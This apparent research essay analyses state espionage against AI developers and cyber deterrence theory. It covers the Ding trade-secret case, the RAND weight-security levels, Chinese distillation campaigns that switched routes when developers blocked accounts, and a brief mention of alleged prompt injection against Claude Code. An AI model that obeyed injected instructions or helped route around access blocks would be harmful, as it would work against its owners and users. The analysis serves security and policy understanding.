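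Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the July campaign and thought they pointed to an interest in policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. Reuters identified one target, former White House official Alex Engler, who thought the email felt slightly off and asked colleagues about it.

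Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, since many others besides Chinese intelligence officers want to know what Washington plans to do about chip exports. The malware and servers are harder to explain if the attribution is wrong, and Proofpoint had been watching the group since at least April 2025.

### Employees

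The best-documented theft from an AI developer, and the only one here that a court has tested, was by an employee who already had a login and so didn't need to break in. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. They said he had copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

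The files described the chips, software and data centre systems that Google uses to train and run its AI. A company trying to build its own AI computing centre could save a lot of time with them, though they contained no model weights.

Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A person can meet this test by setting out to benefit China, and hoping for Chinese subsidies, even if no official asked for the files. The public case against Ding is mostly about his own business ambitions.

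The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Limiting access to weights would have done little to stop Ding, because many engineers need to know how the data centres work.

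### Suppliers

According to RAND, attackers could also reach a model through three kinds of supplier: those that provide the developer's equipment or services, those whose code the developer builds into its own, and those that hold the developer's information.

The cases at OpenAI's suppliers are less alarming than this list. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that hackers had stolen data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. The hackers got names and email addresses of some business customers, which would be useful for phishing, but nothing from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't blame a state.

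Microsoft is a more important supplier because it provides much of OpenAI's computing, and the evidence linking a state to a breach there is strong. In early 2024 Microsoft announced that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had read its executives' emails and then used what they found to get into some of its source code. Microsoft didn't report any effect on OpenAI, and the hackers seem to have been looking mainly for what Microsoft knew about them. Still, a company that rents computers can't be more secure than their owner, and Microsoft took weeks to notice the breach despite having one of the largest security teams in the world.

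### Distillation

Most of the accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation. A developer sends a model a huge number of questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that this is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. American developers object when competitors distil their models, because their terms of use forbid it.

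Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software query its models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to Mahmood's written testimony for a hearing that April.

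The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy customer could easily reach, so no single account needed to stand out. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

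In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and a billion of them make about 750 million words.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The firms allegedly sent their questions through fake accounts, cloud companies and resellers that remove the customer's identity, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies also said the $5.6 million often cited as DeepSeek's training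 cost left out the cost of data it got this way.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. News reports have sometimes blurred this distinction. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) begins by saying that the White House had accused "China-backed actors", but then describes a memo about "mostly China-based actors". A private company in Hangzhou can be China-based without government backing. However, according to CyberScoop, the agencies also took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, so it would be surprising if the government had paid no attention to them.

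The Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The evidence presumably comes largely from the American developers, who can see their own traffic but also compete with the accused. It is still fairly persuasive, because several developers separately reported the same behaviour, with Google describing similar attempts on Gemini. The use of thousands of accounts under false names also suggests an effort to hide the activity.

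#### Why distillation differs from a break-in

Someone who distils a model never enters the developer's network. They ask questions and get answers, as any customer does, though perhaps under a false name. They can't read the staff's emails, delete files, interfere with the training of the next model or leave a way back in. If the developer closes the accounts, the distiller keeps only the answers already saved.

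Distillation also gives an attacker less than theft would, because stolen weights are an exact copy, while distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities and has to be repeated whenever the developer releases a better model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the White House accused Moonshot AI in July 2026 of trying to extract proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, five months after Anthropic had complained about the same company and an earlier Claude model.

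Some specialists see distillation as closer to theft. RAND lists it among the ways to steal a model, because its study covers mimicking models as well as copying them. Mahmood sets it beside ordinary espionage and calls such methods "inherently escalatory". Grouping them makes sense when the concern is commercial loss, because a company that spends billions on a model may not care much how a rival got its abilities. But distillation gives a state no power to damage anything, so it adds nothing to mutual vulnerability. In the September advisory, the agencies also accused MiniMax of trying prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI will read, against Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. This is harder to classify, because an injected instruction can make a tool do something its owner doesn't want, which is closer to hacking.

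### Attacks on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have reported attacks too, though even less is publicly known about them. On 27 January 2025, the day its chatbot became the most popular free app in Apple's store, DeepSeek suffered a large cyberattack, according to Babel's *FT*. The company temporarily limited new registrations. A Chinese security company described floods of traffic meant to overwhelm the service, and Chinese state media emphasised that the attacking computers had American IP addresses.

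There is no good evidence that a state was responsible. The addresses the traffic came from reveal little about who was behind it, because attackers of this kind generally use other people's hijacked machines. Flooding a victim with traffic doesn't require getting into its network. Criminals, pranksters and competitors can all rent such attacks cheaply, and a newly famous company attracts all of them.

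DeepSeek's defences looked poor that week. Researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It contained users' chats and secret keys for other software. Any competent intelligence agency could have found it too. DeepSeek's security may have improved a great deal since.

Chinese officials seem to worry at least as much about people as about hackers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* mentions reports that DeepSeek's employees had to hand in their passports, and that China had advised AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States and its allies. Chinese state media have also claimed that the United States spies on Chinese AI developers, but the claim is too general to add much.

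Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so a foreign spy can download them. The secrets left to steal from those companies are unreleased models, research and plans. The two countries' AI industries are therefore rather unequally exposed to theft, but publishing weights does not protect a Chinese training run from sabotage.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's five security levels are the usual measure of how hard it would be for a state to steal a leading American model. To build them, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. They collected 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and storming the building. They then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was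 for each class.

If the score for a class is above 1, the matching security level must include a defence against that method. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
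| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for all access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

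The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mainly how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A leading AI model could plausibly be a target of one of those few.

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's machines slows the theft of a model's weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second will have them all in less than six hours, perhaps overnight. If the hardware allows only one megabyte a second, the theft takes about 23 days, and somebody may notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful. Others said the limits wouldn't work and would hurt legitimate customers, because the same machines have to send out the model's answers.

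The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. A few thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's security levels measure only how well a developer protects model weights from theft. They do not cover the protection of research secrets, or attacks that corrupt a model or make it unavailable. A developer at SL4 could therefore still have its research secrets stolen. Some of the same defences would hinder saboteurs, who also need access to the developer's systems, but limiting outgoing data does nothing against someone who only wants to stop a training run.

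### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a scale designed by RAND. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters, whose story Daily Sabah carried, couldn't verify the ratings. Many outlets repeated the report within a day, but all relied on the same two people. Although RAND designed the scale, it didn't necessarily rate the companies.

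Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said openly that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). SL3 is the level that should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. If she is right, the companies may have gaps that a skilled criminal group could use, not just a foreign intelligence agency.

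Anthropic had already admitted much of this in an August 2026 risk report. According to Free Press Journal, the company said its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Companies seldom disclose their own weaknesses, so the admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings. The claim about competitors is less reliable, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks and looks better if everyone has the same problem.

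Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and needed cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported.

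In response to the threat, Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the computers its developers use, according to a company spokesperson cited by the Israeli news site Ynet. Six weeks is a long delay in this industry, so the company probably doesn't consider the threat remote.

OpenAI had tightened its security earlier. In 2025 The Decoder, also drawing on the *Financial Times*, described fingerprint checks, stricter entry rules at data centres, and systems that stayed off the internet unless someone approved a connection. OpenAI told only selected employees about new projects. Babel reported that staff working on one model had to check that a colleague was cleared for it before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to any particular incident. Most of these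 measures resemble RAND's requirements for SL3, which is consistent with the rating the company reportedly received a year and a half later.

Rosen thinks that to go further, companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow their research. No developer wants to do that alone while its competitors carry on. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified information about the threats they face.

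AI companies have also acquired secrets that intelligence agencies would want more than almost any chatbot. In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to some of the encryption now in use, though not an immediate or widespread one. A method for breaking encryption might fit in a single document, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of two terabytes of model weights for weeks wouldn't noticeably delay the theft of the method.

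### Are states already inside?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state is keeping dormant access to a leading AI developer, the way American agencies say China has at utilities. The September 2026 advisory on AI companies was about distillation. Ynet notes that the *Financial Times* report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. Arnold (2025) wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American labs. He inferred this from China's record of stealing technology, and he meant that they were trying, not that they had succeeded.

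Model weights have leaked before, though no state is known to have helped. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly. In 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model by the French developer Mistral. Both leaks became known because the people responsible posted the files for anyone to download, which a spy would not do.

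The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against some operations than others. A developer might well notice a thief copying a whole model, but copying a research document leaves far less of a trace, and an intruder who holds a working password without using it leaves almost none. If thieves had taken leading developers' model weights several times, someone would probably have noticed and eventually talked, but they could have taken research secrets or passwords many times without anyone knowing.

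Developers should be cautious, because intrusions elsewhere have gone undetected for years. UNC6508 spent 26 months inside a university undetected. If hackers who entered an AI company in January 2025 stayed hidden as long, the company would not find them until March 2027. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years, and the utility in Littleton learned of its intruders only because the FBI called. RAND writes that most advanced hacking groups persist for years before discovery. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

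Even a breach that a company discovers might not become public, at least for a while. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach for more than a year, even though it didn't think a state was involved. A company that found Chinese or Russian hackers might have to keep quiet while the FBI watched them, and it would also have to consider how its customers and investors would react.

Hidden access is probably harder to keep at an AI developer than at a small utility. The leading developers have proper security teams, which Littleton didn't. They also constantly replace hardware, move into new data centres and rewrite their software, so an intruder's passwords and network maps would go out of date much faster than at a substation, where equipment may stay in place for decades.

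The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against large-scale theft. Chinese firms were apparently still paying for billions of tokens through fake accounts in mid-2026, which would be strange if they already had the weights. But an intelligence agency that had stolen a model might not share it with private companies, since a sudden improvement in their products could reveal the theft. The agency might also have stolen one model while the firms were distilling the next.

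At least one state has probably been inside part of a leading developer's office network at some point. The developers' secrets are extremely valuable, Anthropic admits that it can't reliably keep the best hackers out, and states have broken into better-protected targets. It is much less clear whether any state has stolen a current model, and there is almost no public evidence on whether any has prepared to sabotage one.

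Finding an intruder might not settle that last question. An AI developer, unlike a small water company, has a lot of information worth stealing, and a spy would want to stay for years just to keep up with the research.

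## The argument that mutual vulnerability deters attacks

States have broken into far more power companies than they have sabotaged, and nobody has publicly shown that a state has sabotaged a leading AI developer. Perhaps governments hold back because they fear retaliation. Gompert and Saunders argued in detail in *The Paradox of Power* (2011) that the United States and China could restrain each other this way.

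The paradox in their title is that a country becomes more vulnerable as it becomes more powerful. China grew rich by linking its factories, suppliers and banks to one another and to foreign markets, and those links depend on computer networks that others can attack. Defence can't keep up with a capable attacker, because each extra dollar spent on it prevents less damage than the last. As evidence, they say that advanced defensive software has 5 to 10 million lines of code, while the average piece of malware has 170. That comparison means little for power grids, where attackers may need months to build and test a tool for one installation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since most experts agree that a large state's hackers will get through most defences given enough time.

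If neither of two countries can protect itself alone, each depends on the other's restraint. Gompert and Saunders think a state needs deterrence when it can't afford an adequate defence and an attack would do it great harm. Deterrence can work if the victim can retaliate powerfully, the attacker would lose more from retaliation than it gained from the attack, and the victim could identify the attacker well enough to make the threat believable. They thought the United States and China met all these conditions, with qualifications.

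They proposed that each country promise not to be the first to attack networks critical to the other's well-being, such as those that run power grids, banks and transport. The promise wouldn't cover spying. A state whose secrets are stolen usually responds by stealing secrets in return, which it was probably doing already, so the threat of retaliation probably does little to deter spying. They described the theft from Google in Operation Aurora as colossal but didn't think it had substantially harmed the United States. By that standard, the promise probably wouldn't cover copying an AI developer's model weights either, although a government that considers the weights vital to its security might disagree.

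### The attacker's calculation

The core of the argument fits into one inequality. A state attacks if

G > a × r × L

G is what the state expects to gain from attacking, a is the chance that the victim attributes the attack to the state, r is the chance that the victim then retaliates, and L is the loss that retaliation would cause the state. The right-hand side is the state's expected loss from attacking.

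Suppose State A is considering causing a blackout in State B. Using invented numbers, say the blackout is worth 10 units to A, and retaliation would do A 40 units of harm. A estimates a 90% chance that B will identify it as the attacker and, if so, a 50% chance that B will retaliate. The expected harm to A is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18, which is more than 10, so A holds back.

If A decides that B's new government is timid and would retaliate only one time in five, the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2, and A gains more from attacking than it expects to lose. A's opinion of B has changed, though A is as vulnerable as before. With the other numbers fixed, A holds back as long as it puts the chance of retaliation above about 0.28.

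Mutual vulnerability does less to deter spying. Copying documents from B's grid company may be worth only 5 to A, but governments rarely retaliate for espionage. If r, the chance that B retaliates after identifying the spies, is 0.05, A's expected loss is only 1.8, so A keeps spying even though B identifies the spies nine times out of ten. The expected loss is probably even lower, because a government that does respond to spying is more likely to expel diplomats than to do damage worth 40.

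Pre-positioning, like spying, is unlikely to provoke severe retaliation, because the victim has lost no electricity. So even if fear of retaliation prevented every blackout, rival states would still break into each other's grids and stay there. The Volt Typhoon intrusions show that China wasn't deterred from gaining access, but not whether it is deterred from using that access.

No leader has such numbers. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and officials in the same government may believe different things. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, may accept risks that the country's foreign ministry wouldn't.

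### Four ways to discourage an attacker

The inequality covers only retaliation. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (winter 2016–17), by the Harvard political scientist Nye, describes four mechanisms that can hold an attacker back: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms.

The threat in the inequality is punishment. A state can respond to hacking with diplomatic, economic, cyber, military or, in the extreme case, nuclear action. The United States has explicitly reserved the right to use any necessary means.

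Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success. In the case where A expects a timid response and a loss of 7.2, B might reduce A's chance of causing the blackout to 0.7 by separating its networks better and stocking spare transformers. A's expected gain would then be 7, which is less than its expected loss, so the attack would no longer be worthwhile, provided that B would also retaliate for a failed attempt. Nye doubts that denial alone can stop the most capable states, but here it only has to make up for a weak threat of retaliation.

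Entanglement means a successful attack also hurts the attacker, because the two countries depend on each other. Nye's example is a Chinese attack on the American grid, which would damage China's economy through trade. Gompert and Saunders call this a "boomerang" effect and mention that Chinese credit card accounts were cleared through American systems. If the boomerang adds 3 to A's losses, they rise from 7.2 to 10.2 in the timid case, just enough to deter the attack.

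There is some evidence that governments think this way. In 2009 the Chinese military wanted to sell off dollars to punish the United States for supplying arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. The usual counterexample is 1914, when countries that traded heavily with one another went to war. Nye answers that most of their leaders expected a short war with limited losses. Interdependence can also provoke an attack, as in 1941, when an American embargo convinced Japan's leaders that waiting would cripple their country. Washington and Beijing have both tried to depend less on each other since Nye wrote, so mutual vulnerability is probably a weaker deterrent now.

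Norms deter attacks because states that break them risk their reputations. The United States proposed that in peacetime no state should deliberately damage infrastructure that serves the public in another country, and a UN group of experts took up the idea in 2015. Nye prefers rules about targets to rules about software, because a weapon and a harmless program may differ by only one line of code. But the proposed rule doesn't forbid an intruder from waiting inside a power company's network, and it lapses when war begins.

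| Mechanism | What it changes for the attacker | Must the victim know who attacked? | Works least well against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Adds an expected loss | Yes | Attackers who can hide their identity |
| Denial | Lowers the chance of success | No | The most capable states |
| Entanglement | Adds a loss through trade and shared networks | No | Isolated states such as North Korea |
| Norms | Adds a loss of reputation | To some extent | States with little reputation to lose |

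Some scholars object that entanglement and norms aren't really deterrence. Nye considers this mainly a question of words, but the distinction matters here. Entanglement would restrain China even if the United States had no hackers. Only punishment depends on the victim's ability to hurt the attacker in return, so restraint from trade or reputation doesn't support the argument that mutual vulnerability deters attacks.

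### Where the argument could fail

#### Attribution

William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang in 2015.

Gompert and Saunders reply that deterrence doesn't require certain attribution. An attacker has to decide whether to risk being identified without knowing how good the victim's investigators are or how sure its leaders need to be before they respond. In the original example, A holds back if it puts the chance of attribution above 0.5. Few actors could carry out a very large attack, and the victim could infer a motive from the crisis around it. If Los Angeles lost power during a confrontation over Taiwan, the United States would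 suspect China.

The attack on Poland in December 2025 partly supports them. Investigators disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible, but a government may not need to know that to retaliate against Russia. However, staff at the smaller heat plant didn't recognise at first that it was under attack, and if the victim never notices an attack, the chance of attribution is zero.

A crisis also makes it easier to frame somebody, and Nye warns that a third party could try to draw two states into a fight. If A expects to be blamed anyway, it has less reason not to attack. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that B will blame A for a blackout even if A does nothing. Attacking raises that chance to 0.9, which adds only 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 to A's expected losses. A would gain the same amount by attacking, so the threat barely deters it.

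The victim's leaders may also have to convince the public. After the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, the American government blamed North Korea but at first avoided saying how it knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. The doubts faded after a press leak suggested that the Americans had been inside North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source. A government may decide that proving its case isn't worth exposing such a source.

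#### Credibility

Retaliating for a blackout doesn't restore power, and it may provoke another attack. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the Americans would risk New York to defend Berlin. An attacker might similarly doubt that a president would risk more blackouts at home to retaliate for one that had already ended.

An attacker who has a great deal to lose may hold back even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely. But more severe responses are usually less likely. B might be almost certain to impose sanctions, with r at 0.9, but if A would lose only 10 from them, its expected loss is 8.1 and it still gains by attacking. B could also threaten nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 10,000, but if A puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, its expected loss is still only 9. In this example, B needs a threat between these two that is severe enough to deter A but still credible.

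In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) think governments rely too much on denial and should hold states accountable more consistently for unacceptable operations. That would raise r, as long as the penalties are large enough to matter to the attacker.

#### Unequal exposure

Two states can both be vulnerable to retaliation while only one is deterred by it. Suppose A would lose 40 from retaliation against its networks, but B would lose only 15. A's expected loss from attacking is still 18, so it leaves B alone. B's expected loss is only 0.9 × 0.5 × 15 = 6.75, so a gain of 10 is enough to make it attack.

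In 2011 Gompert and Saunders thought that China relied somewhat less on computer networks than the United States, but expected the gap to close as its economy grew. They also thought an economic shock was more politically dangerous for China, where it could threaten the regime and not just the current officeholders. Few of the Chinese analysts they met in Beijing seemed aware of this vulnerability. That would have weakened deterrence, because a country's vulnerability deters its leaders only if they know about it.

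The stronger reply is that A can retaliate by other means, such as sanctions or military force, until B's loss is large enough. This may well restore deterrence, but then A's overall power, rather than the weakness of B's grid, restrains B. For theft from AI developers, retaliation in kind may not be possible, since many Chinese companies already publish their model weights.

#### Showing access without losing it

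A nuclear missile is still dangerous after the enemy has photographed it, but a stolen password is useless once its owner changes it. If state A proves that it can switch off a particular substation, state B will search the network and close the way in. But B may think A is bluffing if A gives no details.

A state can get around this partly by relying on its reputation. Russia has cut off power in Ukraine, so it can be taken seriously elsewhere without revealing what access it has. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the public to know that the United States had offensive capabilities, which it could disclose without naming a target. A state might also give up some access on purpose. Nye wonders whether Russia and China meant the Americans to find their malware in the grid, since both often hide better when they want to.

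These methods can make an attacker fear retaliation in general. They are much less useful for a specific threat, such as "stop this or your capital will go dark on Friday", because the threatened state can use the time before the deadline to look for the intruders. Even a well-earned reputation is based on past operations and doesn't show that a state's hackers have access to anything important today.

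### Crisis instability

So far A has been comparing an attack with peace, but in a crisis it may have to compare an attack now with a war next week. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) explains the Cold War idea of crisis stability, in which a move is stabilising if it reduces the other side's incentive to do something dangerous, such as starting a war. Hidden access to a power grid may have the opposite effect, because the intruder can lose it at any time.

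With the original numbers, A gains 10 by striking now and expects to lose 18, for a net result of 10 − 18 = −8. In peacetime this is worse than doing nothing, which yields 0.

Now suppose that war will come with chance w whatever A does, and that A will then suffer the same loss of 18 even if it has attacked nothing. If A waits, its access to B's grid survives until the war with chance s, and A can still use it to gain 10. If there is no war, A neither gains nor loses. Waiting therefore yields

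w(10s − 18)

A does better by striking first when −8 is greater than this, that is, when w is greater than 8 ÷ (18 − 10s). The threshold is 8 ÷ 13, or about 0.62, if the access has an even chance of surviving, and 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89, if it has a 0.9 chance.

At w = 0.7 and s = 0.5, for example, waiting yields 0.7 × (5 − 18) = −9.1 and striking yields −8. A's leaders may choose to strike because it seems slightly less bad. Fear of retaliation no longer restrains them because they expect to suffer anyway.

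This threshold is lower when A's access is less likely to last. It would drop to 0.44 if A were certain to lose its access before the war. If the access were certain to survive, A would have no reason to strike early. A blackout might also be worth more as a surprise, say 14, than the 10 it would be worth once B's forces are ready. With s at 0.5, A would then strike at any chance of war above about 0.31.

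Gompert and Saunders point out that a surprise cyberattack doesn't protect the attacker from retaliation, as a nuclear strike on the enemy's missiles might. It helps the attacker by disrupting the other side's communications, sensors and operations before the attacker's own fail. They expected both countries to attack military networks early in a war, and thought no agreement would stop them. Military and civilian traffic often share equipment, so such attacks could spread to banks or power companies. Gompert and Saunders wanted to require approval from senior political leaders for any operation that might spread this way.

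They also warn that if one side causes a small outage to show its resolve and persuade the other to back down, the other side could take it for the start of the war and respond accordingly. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whom Nye quotes, point out that a minor outage could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. The victim would have to guess which, possibly within hours.

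Nye is less worried about the pressure to strike first. If a country can retaliate with missiles or sanctions, losing its hackers' access doesn't disarm it, and if engineers can repair the damage, an early attack may achieve little. Martin Libicki, a RAND researcher, argues that cyber operations work best at the right moment, which may not be the beginning of a crisis. If an attacker cuts the power on Monday, engineers may restore it by Wednesday, when the attacker's ships set out.

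Their objections make a blackout less attractive as an opening move but don't remove the problem. The example also makes striking look better than it is, because it treats the chance of war as fixed, when a blackout could start a war that diplomats might have prevented. But frightened leaders may overestimate the chance of war and act on that mistake. Fear of retaliation is probably least reliable as a deterrent in a severe crisis, when both sides would need it most.

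### Theories that start somewhere else

#### Persistent engagement

*Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), by Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, rejects deterrence in cyberspace because it is meant to keep rivals apart, as borders and armies do on land, while connected networks keep them in constant contact. Waiting for an attack and then punishing it therefore gives the other side the initiative. Fischerkeller's summary of that article, *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), adds that skilled hackers can hide their identities, and that unidentified hackers have repeatedly gained more from aggression than they would have from restraint.

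The alternative proposed in Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett's *Letter to the Editor* (2023) is persistent engagement, in which a state's own hackers constantly look for foreign hackers, study their methods, warn potential victims and disrupt operations before they do damage. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018. The letter's example is a Russian network of hijacked devices that the FBI dismantled in March 2022 before anyone had used it against American interests. Goldman worked for Cyber Command, so she had a professional interest in the approach.

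Fischerkeller and his colleagues disagree with Gompert and Saunders less than it seems. They think deterrence has failed against spying, theft and other operations below the level of an armed attack, where the inequality also predicts failure, but they accept that it may work against cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack. An article in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by increasing the resources that attacks require.

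Constantly pursuing the other side's hackers could provoke new forms of retaliation and speed up the spread of hacking tools, according to a critique published by HCSS, a Dutch research institute. It could also make a crisis more dangerous. Removing an intruder's access in peacetime helps the victim because the intruder has nothing left to use. But if the intruder still has some access when a crisis begins and knows the defenders are hunting for it, s falls. In the example, if s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, A would strike once the chance of war reaches 0.62 rather than 0.89. Fischerkeller and his colleagues admit that nobody knows how cyber operations would affect a military crisis between nuclear powers, because as of 2023 no one had used them in one.

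#### The cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma could draw two states into a conflict that neither wants. If state B finds state A's spies in its networks, it may assume that A is preparing an attack and break into A's networks to find out more. A may then discover B's intrusion and fear an attack too.

In the crisis example, a government raises its estimate of w, the chance of war, each time it discovers an intrusion. Finding an intruder in its grid might move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, past the threshold of 0.62, even though the other side has made no decision about war. Buchanan's theory therefore allows that fear of retaliation can restrain states, but it implies that the intrusions deterrence fails to stop can weaken the remaining restraint.

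#### The capability/vulnerability paradox

*Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) describes a paradox like the one in Gompert and Saunders' title but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Its example is the SA-3, an old air-defence missile. An analogue version has an advertised chance of about 0.5 of destroying its target, and an upgraded digital version 0.72 to 0.99. But the new radar relies on software and a network connection, which an enemy can attack, and its crew may no longer know how to operate it without them.

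Digital systems make an army hard to beat, but an army that depends on them is easy to beat when they fail. A weaker opponent has to strike those systems first to have any chance, and the stronger side knows this, so it also has a reason to go first. Gompert and Saunders expect shared vulnerability to make both sides cautious, whereas Schneider thinks it can make both rush to attack. She considers states most stable when they use digital technology but can still fight without it. The same may be true of power companies whose crews can still run the grid by hand.

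Schneider has since changed her mind about what makes leaders strike. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, she said she had expected uncertainty to be the main danger. But players in her war games who were unsure about cyber operations became anxious and slowed down. Players became more willing to attack when they were confident of the result, which she thinks happens when a system depends on a few central points, such as data centres. War games are imperfect evidence because players lose nothing real, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also emphasises confidence, and possibly misplaced certainty, over fear.

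Schneider was discussing nuclear command systems, but her reasoning suggests a difference between attacking power grids and attacking AI developers. An attacker can't be sure how far a blackout would spread through a grid as varied as the American one. A state trying to slow a rival's AI work might be more confident of the result, because the largest training runs depend on a few computing centres, but it would still have to gain access to their systems. Under MAIM, the threat of such an attack would serve as a deterrent.

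#### Too slow or too weak to matter

All these theories assume that cyber operations can do serious harm when a state wants them to. Maschmeyer doubts this in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He compares hacking with older kinds of subversion, in which spies infiltrated an organisation and turned it against its owners. Secrecy makes such operations cheap and fairly safe, but it also limits them. Hackers want to act fast, cause large effects and keep control, but improving one of these usually worsens the other two.

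A group in a hurry will probably have to settle for a small effect or risk one it can't control. A large, controlled blackout takes a long time to prepare because the group has to study the network, and the defenders may find the group first. Russia's record in Ukraine, Maschmeyer's main case, fits this pattern fairly well. In 2022, Sandworm spent about four months or more inside a network to cause an outage that lasted less than a day.

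If Maschmeyer is right, states may leave each other's grids alone even if they aren't afraid. Suppose an attacker can realistically gain 2 from a blackout instead of 10, and must spend 3 units of effort preparing it. The attack isn't worth the effort even if r is zero.

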